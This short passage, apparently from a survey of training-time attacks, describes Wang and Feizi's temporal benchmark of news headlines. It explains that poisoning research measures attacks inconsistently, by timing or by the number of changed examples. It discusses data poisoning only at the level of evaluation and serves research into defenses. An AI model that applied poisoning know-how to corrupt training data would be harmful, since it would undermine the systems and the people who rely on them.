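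Training-time research has some shared tests. Wang and Feizi's temporal benchmark contains 191,939 news headlines from 2012 to 2017 in 41 categories. For each month in the second half of the period, a model trained only on earlier headlines has to classify that month's headlines. The benchmark measures an attack by its timing, but most other poisoning papers use the number of changed examples. They don't all count those examples in the same way, so researchers have no common scale for comparing most training-time defenses.
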